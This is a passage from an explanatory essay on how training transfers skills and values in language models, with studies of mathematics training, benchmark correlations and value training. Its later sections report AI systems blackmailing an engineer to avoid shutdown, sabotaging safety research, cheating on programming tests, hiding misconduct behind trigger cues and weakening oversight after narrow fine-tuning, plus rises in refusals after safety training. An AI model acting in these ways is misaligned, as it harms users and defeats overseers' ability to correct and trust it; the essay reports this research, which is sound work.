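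The experiment by Huan and colleagues has no equivalent of an active control group, which would be a copy trained for just as long on something other than mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) in effect supplied one. They trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was rewarded for each correct answer to a mathematics problem. Another answered ordinary chat requests, and a separate model trained on people's preferences scored its replies without correct answers to compare them with.

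| Test | Before | After mathematics | After chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

The model trained on mathematics gained 24.4 points in programming and only 8.2 on the main mathematics test, a transfer ratio of about 3. But the model trained on chat gained almost as much in programming, so most of the improvement was not specific to mathematics training.

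It is more useful to compare training on a different subject with training on the tested one. On the main mathematics test, chat training produced 93 percent of the gain that mathematics training did. On the two conversation tests, mathematics training produced 45 and 71 percent of the gain from chat training. Mathematics training did not improve answers to science questions, although the larger model in Huan and colleagues' experiment had gained 15 points on the same test.

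One possible explanation is that both kinds of training work like the hint in the radiation experiments, by getting the model to use abilities it already had. Yin and colleagues' finding that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and programming supports this. But training changed more than the form of the answers. On the main mathematics test, the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6 percent to about 20 percent, while formatting errors were rare throughout. The trained models also solved more competition problems than the original when each had up to 32 attempts, so training didn't just make the original model's occasional successes more frequent.

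These results fit Soares's view better than most of the human experiments do. Two very different kinds of training improved mathematics and programming by similar amounts, as he would expect if both rewarded the same general habits. But any such habits helped much less with conversation, and pre-training had already exposed the model to all of these subjects.

### Which subjects help which

Experiments with more subjects show more uneven transfer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small models on one of six subjects at a time, with 1,000 problems each. Scores on simulation problems rose by 14.6 percentage points after training on tables, but by only 5.0 after training on mathematics. Mathematics, the subject that developers use most for this kind of training, was among the least useful for improving scores on the others. Training on a random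 mixture of all six gave better results on every subject than training on any single one.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for mathematics. It compares four subjects using the accuracy that a mathematical proof guarantees, which may be well below a model's actual accuracy. Training on one subject raised the guaranteed accuracy on another in nine of 12 pairings. Training on mathematics raised it for all three other subjects, including by 25.9 points for general reasoning. The two papers may disagree because they use different subjects and measures. We don't yet have good grounds for calling mathematics either the best or the worst subject for transfer.

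Yang and colleagues also offer something that Thorndike's theory of identical elements never had, a way to estimate in advance how much two tasks share. A model's behaviour depends on a very large number of internal settings. For any subject, the training algorithm can calculate which way to move each setting to improve performance. If two subjects call for similar movements, practice at one should help with the other. For one small step of training on subject A,

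improvement on B ≈ step size × (A's movements · B's movements),

where the dot means multiplying the two movements for each setting and adding up the results. Take a model with only two settings. If A calls for movements of 3 and 1, and B for 2 and −1, the sum is 6 − 1 = 5, so training on A helps B. If B calls for −1 and 2, the sum is −3 + 2 = −1, and training on A harms B.

Yang and colleagues used a version of this estimate to choose which subject to train on next. Average accuracy was up to 2.8 points higher than with a method based only on how quickly the model was learning each subject. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the estimate measures something real.

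The estimate shares a limitation with the theory of identical elements. It is the same whichever subject comes first, so it predicts that two subjects will either both help or both harm each other. Yet *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds* reports that training on mathematics helped with SQL, a language for searching databases, while training on SQL lowered the figure for mathematics by 4.0 points. The estimate describes only one small training step, and thousands of steps on SQL may change a model so much that it no longer applies.

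### A general factor in benchmark scores

A model that scores well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually scores well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

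As with mental tests in people, a single dimension can therefore summarize much of the data. How much depends on the models and benchmarks:

- In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one dimension accounts for about half of the variation across a large set of benchmarks.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75 percent, for 156 models and 10 benchmarks.
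- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 percent for 19 models and five benchmarks. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60 percent.

Such figures don't establish far transfer, because a general factor could appear without any transfer. Suppose a model's skill in law depends only on how much legal text it was trained on, and its skill in programming only on how much code. A developer trains a small model on a little of both, a medium one on ten times as much of each, and a large one on a hundred times as much. The models score 40, 60 and 80 in law and 30, 50 and 70 in programming. The two scores correlate perfectly, even though adding only code to the training data would not improve a model's law score.

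Real models resemble this example because newer ones usually have more data, computing power and parameters than older ones. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates the correlations, because a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost anything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 tasks, which fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for the number of parameters in each model. The remaining correlation could reflect a shared ability, but it could also reflect better data, which he didn't adjust for.

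The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92 percent of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. The later group had only four models, so the difference could easily be chance. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides performance into eight separate skills, and attributes most high scores to a match between a model's training and the skill tested. However, its statistical method tends to split performance into distinct skills even when a general factor exists.

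Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same test scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability lies behind all the tests, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller dimension of the scores. Models high on this dimension are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at images and advanced mathematics, and nearly all are versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, which apparently did not make Claude exceptional at mathematics.

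The training experiments are better evidence because they change one thing at a time. They suggest that the truth lies between the two, since practice at one subject usually helps with others, but by widely varying amounts.

### The student who drills one subject

Sutskever thinks current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and says that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that developers choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind. This would explain how a model could score well on benchmarks but,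 when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

Sutskever's comparison describes over-specialized training well, but it doesn't show that models transfer skills worse than people do. The first student is a person, and chess masters with 10,000 hours of practice have ordinary memories for most other things. The second student does well because of what Sutskever calls the "it" factor, a talent that was there before the 100 hours, so the difference between the two students may be a selection effect. His stronger point is that people need little practice. He notes that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, although he grants that evolution may have given people a head start in vision and movement. He thinks this explanation is less plausible for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone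 for them.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that models improve by practising particular tasks rather than by accumulating a single general ability. He points to their uneven abilities. A model could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but still be far from able to practise law, and lose at tic-tac-toe. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores. Human skills can be uneven too, as the children in Indian markets show.

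Reed's explanation is that for most jobs, the training text describes the work but doesn't record anyone doing it. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude writes persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed concludes that models will master most other jobs only by doing them in the real economy.

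Reed also points out that AI companies buy many custom-made training tasks, including some that fix a single weakness and take an engineer a week to build. He suggests this would be unnecessary if skills transferred widely. That inference is weak, because direct practice is usually better than practice at something else, so a company in a hurry would pay for it even if transfer were good. Reed allows that reinforcement learning may generalize better than he thinks, but says he would have expected the companies to have demonstrated it by now.

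### Forecasts, physics and ciphers

By late 2026, general-purpose models were doing well at some tasks that seem very different from chat and programming. How strongly these results count against Reed depends on how much developers had trained the models for each task.

In forecasting, models caught up with professionals within about a year. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals' lead had been 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By the summer of 2026 it was 0.26, far too small to distinguish from luck. In another Metaculus contest, an AI system was in first place on August 20, as reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by Robert de Neufville. A year earlier he had written that models couldn't compete with the best people. (He has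 since worked with a company that makes such systems.)

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that these systems usually combine an ordinary model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that guides it through a long research process. The program can make up for a failure to transfer by telling the model which methods to use, much as the hint did in the radiation experiments. The program seems to matter a good deal, because a team of all 274 AI systems did 12 points worse than the professionals, although some of the weaker entries may also have used weaker models. So forecasting is good evidence of what models can do with guidance, but weaker evidence of what they do unprompted.

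Physics calculations are closer to what models are trained on. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests how well AI agents solve theoretical physics problems on their own. Calculations with a single correct answer suit reinforcement learning, and textbooks are full of worked examples, so Reed could reasonably attribute success on such problems to practice.

Old ciphers are harder for him to explain. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an engineer, Carter Church, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read, in six hours, a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. Successes attract more attention than failures, but this one was not isolated. Code-breakers described AI as a turning point, and some had mixed feelings about how easily it solved puzzles that people had long failed to solve. Developers might have trained models on ciphers that people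 had already solved, but they could not have rewarded correct answers to these ones, because nobody knew the answers.

An account of another case shows which skills the model used. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes a description of how it read a message from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The user only asked it to try the unbroken messages on a website. The model then

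1. picked the message that looked most promising, and suspected that it was related to another one on the site;
2. guessed that the original text contained the place name "Rosenow" twice in a row;
3. wrote a simulator of the Enigma machine, and a program to search for settings that fitted the guess;
4. ran the search until it found the key and the text.

Programming is probably the skill developers have trained most heavily, and people have written a great deal about how wartime codebreakers attacked Enigma. Each part of the task was therefore close to something the model had seen or practised. Without guidance, the model had to notice which parts were relevant and put them together. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed at this step.

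Reed could say that the model had practised all the components, but if that is enough, his theory predicts much less than it seems to. Almost any task people can do at a computer consists of parts that appear somewhere in the training, and a model that can combine them can do many jobs it never practised as a whole. His argument is more convincing for work that depends on information nobody has written down, such as which drone design would help most in a particular war.

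Soares expects a dangerous system to be skilled in fields far outside its training. The cipher results suggest that a system could do new and difficult things without any one skill transferring far, because training on almost everything leaves few tasks whose parts are all unfamiliar. Developers might make values similarly broad by training them in equally varied situations, even if no single lesson in honesty transferred far.

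## Narrow training that changed a model's conduct broadly

Training on one narrow task can also change a model's conduct in unrelated situations. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. They then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world.

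*Nature* published a version of Betley and colleagues' paper in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful or malicious answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original. One answer proposed that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful conduct that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

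After training, the model showed the trained behaviour about 80 percentage points more often and gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20 points more often, a transfer ratio of about 0.25. When the researchers reworded the questions to look more like programming tasks, 65 percent of the answers were misaligned, a ratio of about 0.8. The ratio for memory training in people was 0.05 or less. The model's ratios are probably somewhat high, because the researchers picked questions that might bring out bad answers.

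The effect varies with the model and the bad examples used in training. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model, changed most among the models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned. Much smaller models can change even more. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, reports that Turner and colleagues got 40 percent misaligned answers from a model with 14 billion parameters, while 99 percent of its answers still made sense. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of misaligned answers of 27 percent after narrow training on medicine or sport and 35 percent after training on finance, using 168 prompts from outside those subjects.

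Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. A copy of the model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Another copy trained on the same insecure replies, but with users who had asked for flawed code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. It didn't become broadly misaligned either. Since the code was the same, learning to write insecure code can't by itself explain the harmful answers. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request mattered because a well-meaning assistant might write flawed code for a teacher, but would not secretly give it to a user who wanted working software.

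### A character the model already had

The leading explanation is that the training strengthens a kind of character the model learned from its pre-training text, which is by and about all sorts of people, including swindlers and villains. When the model trains on insecure code, it could learn a narrow rule about programming, or it could become more like someone who would secretly harm a user. Either would help it predict the replies, but the second also brings in the character's other habits. Soligo and colleagues found that models represent the narrow rule and the broad change in character separately, and that fine-tuning produces the broad change by default.

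Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognizable theme. The search had four steps:

1. They recorded the model's activity on 44 prompts before and after training on bad examples.
2. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active.
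3. They added a multiple of each feature to the original model's activity, to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the misaligned models, to see whether that helped.
4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects and read the texts that activated them.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

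Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of search in four open models. Adding single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them nearly back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that removing such stories from training would make a model immune.

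Wang and colleagues produced the same effect as insecure code by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which a model called o3-mini received only a score for each bad answer. This rules out that the models had merely copied a malicious writer's style. Some of the models' written reasoning mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

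The change was easy to reverse. After Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on 120 examples of good health advice, a subject unrelated to the original training, brought the rate down to 0.5 percent. The model could evidently still behave as well as it had before, much as Gick and Holyoak's students still remembered the general's story and needed only a hint to use it.

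*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead favours the explanation that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests this explanation is incomplete. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But safety training does seem to offer some protection in reinforcement learning, where the versions without it became considerably more misaligned.

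### Learning to cheat

In those experiments, researchers deliberately trained models to behave badly, but Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that similar misconduct can develop when a model learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks where cheating was possible. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the model learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage AI safety research.

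Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced this wider misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). MacDiarmid and colleagues think it works because a model learns in pre-training to associate cheating with bad character, and permission breaks the association. The class on computer security may have worked the same way. Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

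Training a model to cheat had a milder and narrower effect in an OpenAI study. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, and it gave no misaligned answers on their main test. It did, however, become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage human oversight.

### How broad and how coherent the change is

Reported misalignment rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Most studies use another model to judge the answers. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. It also objects that many studies use about 50 questions, and some fewer than ten.

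Gupta and colleagues' most informative experiment tested whether training examples need to be harmful to cause misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on harmless but odd material. The model's coherent answers were misaligned 5.9 percent of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.5 percent of the time after training on toilet humour and similar material. Comparisons with models trained on secure code can't reveal this effect, because secure code isn't odd. Some of the misalignment in other studies may therefore come from training on anything unusual. This is unlikely to account for misalignment rates of 27 to 35 percent on 168 prompts, although the models and judges were different. Gupta and colleagues don't dismiss the findings, but they want researchers to measure and subtract such effects before attributing misalignment to a particular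 mechanism.

The misaligned models also misbehave in different ways. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more suggestions of illegal acts but not to more factual errors. Several related personas seem to be involved, rather than one.

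Dubiński and colleagues, including Betley, found that misalignment can also be hidden. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. The table shows similar results from their other experiments, with the original experiment for comparison.

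| Model and training | Ordinary questions, % misaligned | Questions with cues from the training, % misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only (original experiment) | 20 | 65 |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | Under 0.4 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Under 2.1 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a good purpose | Near 0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0 | 0.4 |

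The fourth row revises the finding about the class. Giving a good reason for the request had mostly limited GPT-4.1's misalignment to questions that mentioned preparing class materials, and GPT-4o showed almost none even on those questions. Inoculation prompting had the same weakness in these experiments, and a harmless instruction similar to the one used in training sometimes brought the misconduct back. The problem was smaller when a model trained on its own answers or on written reasoning, and Anthropic's method included both.

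Surface cues thus affect a model's conduct much as they affected whether people thought of the radiation problem. But in the models, the cue brought back a range of bad conduct. A prompt that looked like a programming task could lead to extreme opinions or lies about other subjects.

### Teaching reasons

If narrow training can strengthen a bad character, it might also strengthen a good one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which earlier models had sometimes done in fictional test scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

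The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 percent. They then used examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1 percent.

Training on conversations that looked much less like the tests worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, but Claude faced no dilemma itself and took no action. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Before training, Claude had rewritten each reply to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

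Practising moral reasoning had little visible effect on how ethics professors behave, so it is surprising that practising giving moral advice changed Claude's conduct so much. A possible explanation is that a model learning to give thoughtful advice may also be learning to play a character who would act on it, whereas a professor can analyse a dilemma without becoming a different person.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on stories had no consistent benefit in realistic tests.

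Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed more directly that reasons can determine what a model learns from an example. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about an assistant's taste in cheese. In the first copy's documents, the assistant liked certain cheeses because they were affordable. In the second copy's, it liked them because they were American. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

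The same method also reduced more serious misconduct. Li and colleagues tested two versions of the open model Qwen in scenarios where it could harm people to avoid being replaced. Training on documents explaining the desired values, then on examples of good conversations, cut misconduct from 68 to 5 percent in one version and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Training on examples with written reasoning but without the documents left misconduct at 48 and 14 percent. But with far more examples, the second version did about as well without the documents.

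The researchers also compared teaching models rules alone with teaching them rules and explanations. Models that had learned only the rules sometimes twisted them to justify a harmful act. One version of Qwen did this 20 percent of the time with rules alone, 12 percent after the researchers added more detailed rules, and 2 percent after they added explanations.

### Rewarding good conduct

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning could spread good conduct as widely as it had spread bad conduct. They replaced 5 percent of a model's training with difficult conversations in 12 areas, such as medicine, law and engineering, and rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. A second model trained for just as long on the usual material.

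On new conversations of the trained kind, the first model scored 60.7 percent and the second 40.6. The first model also averaged 9.1 points higher on 53 other tests of safety and good conduct, doing better on 44 and significantly worse on three. The transfer ratio is therefore 9.1 points divided by 20.1, or about 0.45. This is similar to the 0.36 that Huan and colleagues' model achieved between mathematics and other reasoning, excluding the planning test. The two experiments used different models and different tests, and we don't know how similar the tests were to the training, so we can't tell from them whether skills or values transfer better.

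A third model served as an active control. It was trained on the same conversations as the first but rewarded for being helpful and following instructions. The first model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests, and the third on none. The difference must have come from the reward for good conduct, not the subject matter.

In the strictest test of transfer, the special conversations covered only health. The resulting model still did better than the ordinary model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. On programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, it scored 40 percent for not cheating, compared with 14 percent for the ordinary model. This is a large improvement, but the model still cheated often.

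Some of the gains may come from refusing more often. The model trained on all 12 areas refused 24 percent of the time on the safety tests, compared with 13 percent for the ordinary model, and refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. The average gain was only 3.6 points on 16 tests built from real users' conversations, which is consistent with this possibility, but those tests also covered different kinds of conduct.

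Jagadeesh and colleagues also examined whether OpenAI models that did well on one test of conduct did well on others. The average correlation between tests was about 0.11, lower than the 0.2 between different tests of children's honesty. A single dimension accounted for 28 percent of the variation, more than chance would produce. So although training can improve many kinds of good conduct at once, good conduct in models isn't a single trait that a developer can increase.

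### Which way conduct spreads

Soares argues that general habits of thought help skills transfer to new situations and that values have no equivalent. These experiments weaken that argument for language models. In human writing, certain traits tend to appear together in the same person, and a model that learns one of them seems to pick up the others. This gives values a way to carry over into situations that no developer planned for.

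Broad generalization doesn't ensure that the right values carry over. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions until they fine-tuned it on 6,000 programming examples. Anthropic's model learned to sabotage because its training rewarded cheating, though nobody had rewarded sabotage. If a model can exploit a flaw in a developer's scoring, its character may change along with its behaviour on the flawed task. These results support Soares's worry that developers' intended values are fragile, but the problem here was that bad values spread, rather than that good values failed to spread, as he expects.

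Training on a good value can also have unwanted effects. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more inclined to flatter users. To see how common such side effects are, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They scored an improvement as

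spread = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

If a model acted on a value in 60 percent of difficult cases before training on a different value and 70 percent afterwards, the spread would be the 10-point gain divided by the 40 points of possible improvement, or 0.25. A decline would make the spread negative.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. Developers describe the values they want in words, but the similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless for predicting the effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing a model's internal activity when it acted on each value worked better, with a correlation of 0.45. The maximum for any method of this kind was about 0.89.

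## Value training that did not reach new situations

Training on insecure code changed models' conduct in situations unrelated to programming, but other attempts to teach a model values have changed its conduct only in situations similar to the examples. One reason is that examples of good conduct usually fit more than one rule. Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. She probably wants to understand her options, but an assistant observing her choices could conclude that she likes family doctors.

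### Two explanations for the same choices

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models resolve this ambiguity. A model reads about a user's past choices between two AI tools, in which a value always goes with a matter of taste. For example, the user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The last question swaps the styles, and the model must predict whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm but writes informally or one that is fair but writes formally. The first answer follows the value, and the second follows the style.

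The researchers used 11 values, including keeping promises, repairing past wrongs and respecting tradition, and 20 matters of taste that people had rated as shallow. Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta followed the value only 30 percent of the time on average, ranging from 23 to 40 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the models had usually learned the matter of taste from the examples instead of the value.

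Giving the models more examples did not help. They followed the value 31 percent of the time with the fewest examples and 30 percent with 20 or 40. Every past choice fits both explanations equally well, so by Bayes' rule more examples couldn't change the odds between them. The 30 percent therefore reflects which explanation the models favoured before they saw any examples. There is some reason to favour style, because formal writing is visible in every sentence, while a concern about harm has to be inferred.

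Instructing the models to go by the deeper value raised the figure only to 33 percent, and asking them to reason before answering lowered it to 25 percent. The models did well when the researchers told them which values were involved, whereas the students needed only a hint to use the general's story.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested people only on an easier task, in which participants knew which value the user preferred and didn't have to choose between value and style. Participants got 91 percent right, but they might have done much worse on the models' test. The researchers also concede that following the value isn't always right, since people sometimes choose by style.

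The test has limited bearing on Soares's claim because its "training" consisted of examples in the prompt, which don't change the model itself, and because predicting what a user will choose is a capability rather than a value. The result is more relevant to Millidge's hope that people can pass their preferences on to AI systems, since it suggests that examples alone may pass on the wrong ones. When Li and colleagues trained two models on identical conversations about cheese, documents explaining the preferences determined which rule each model learned.

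### From conversation to action

Developers originally taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly in conversation. In late 2024, three papers reported that these refusals weakened when the models worked as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. A model that would not explain how to do something harmful would often do it when it had the tools. GPT-4o's refusals weakened considerably, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused about 85 percent of harmful tasks in one set of tests.

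This looks like a value that failed to transfer, but the models may also have failed to foresee the consequences of their actions, which would be a failure of capability. In some of the tests, models did better when they reasoned before acting, which fits the capability explanation.

A fair comparison would also measure how much skill the models lost when they acted as agents. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests in conversation but 60 percent as an agent, so it keeps about 63 percent of its refusals. If it can correctly describe how to do 90 percent of harmless tasks but completes only 40 percent of them as an agent, it keeps about 44 percent of its skill. The value would then have transferred better than the skill, even though the fall in refusals is alarming.

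Recent evidence suggests that good results in conversation don't guarantee good results for agents. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well on standard safety tests as its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. When Anthropic tested it as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with legitimate security work and with tasks that could serve either purpose, so it may have become more willing to help with security tasks of every kind.

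Anthropic ran the agent tests without the released product's additional safeguards, so the results show the model's own tendencies rather than what a customer could get it to do. The results also don't compare the same requests in both settings, so the current size of the gap is unclear.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

Another way to teach values is to train a model on documents about AI systems that behave well. Models learn how people expect AI to behave from their pre-training text, which includes many descriptions of AI turning against humans. Cameron Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI shifted models' answers in the corresponding direction. Models trained on the documents about well-behaved AI chose the better action about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for those trained on the documents about badly behaved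 AI.

In March 2026 OpenAI tested how far this effect extends. It started with a pre-trained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which an AI system chooses a good action, and another on the same number in which the system chooses a bad one. A third copy got no extra documents. The documents were written as news articles, scientific papers, lectures and film plots. In one, an AI system that checks another system's code has to choose whether to deceive or tell the truth, and it chooses the truth.

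This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pre-training and reasoning training. All three copies then had the same reasoning training in mathematics, programming and question answering, and no safety training. They ended up about equally good at science and programming.

| Test | Closeness to the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems | Very close: the documents grew out of these questions | Good documents best, bad documents worst |
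| Multiple-choice questions based on an AI safety textbook | Slightly further | A smaller difference |
| Seven tests in conversation | Further | Good and bad documents about equal on five |
| Agent tasks, including programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating | Furthest | No significant difference on average |

The two exceptions in conversation favored different copies. The copy trained on good documents was less inclined to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, while the copy trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's well-being. On every conversation test, both did at least as well as the copy that got no documents. The researchers suggest that reading either kind of document about AI misconduct may make the subject more prominent to a model and so help it learn good conduct later.

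The effect weakened as the tests became less like the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth's training effects did, but that may not be the only reason it weakened. On the conversation and agent tests, the reasoning training changed conduct more than the documents had, so it may have overwhelmed their effect. OpenAI also used only one set of documents and isn't sure it was large enough. Finally, the tests closest to the training asked the model to pick an action in a story. The model could do this well by learning how such stories usually go, so it may never have acquired a value that could transfer.

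Anthropic had more success reducing blackmail with its documents about Claude's constitution and stories about good AI. The two results conflict less than they first appear to, because blackmail was also the test on which OpenAI's good documents clearly did better than its bad ones. Anthropic's documents also described the character of the model it was training, while OpenAI's described various fictional systems, which a model has less reason to take as descriptions of itself.

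### Which values travel together

Developers could choose training that generalizes further if they knew in advance which values spread to which others. In their October 2026 study of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, Liu and colleagues trained four open models on 49 of the values, one at a time. They left the other 17 out of the main comparison because public data sets contained too few examples of them. One method used 4,000 pairs of replies to train the model to favour the reply that better expressed the value. The other trained it to imitate 5,000 replies that expressed the value.

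The researchers then tested the models in 11,188 situations that set two values against each other. In one, a gardener who has found conflicting advice about pruning roses before a frost demands a definite yes or no. The assistant can give a clear answer or admit that it isn't sure.

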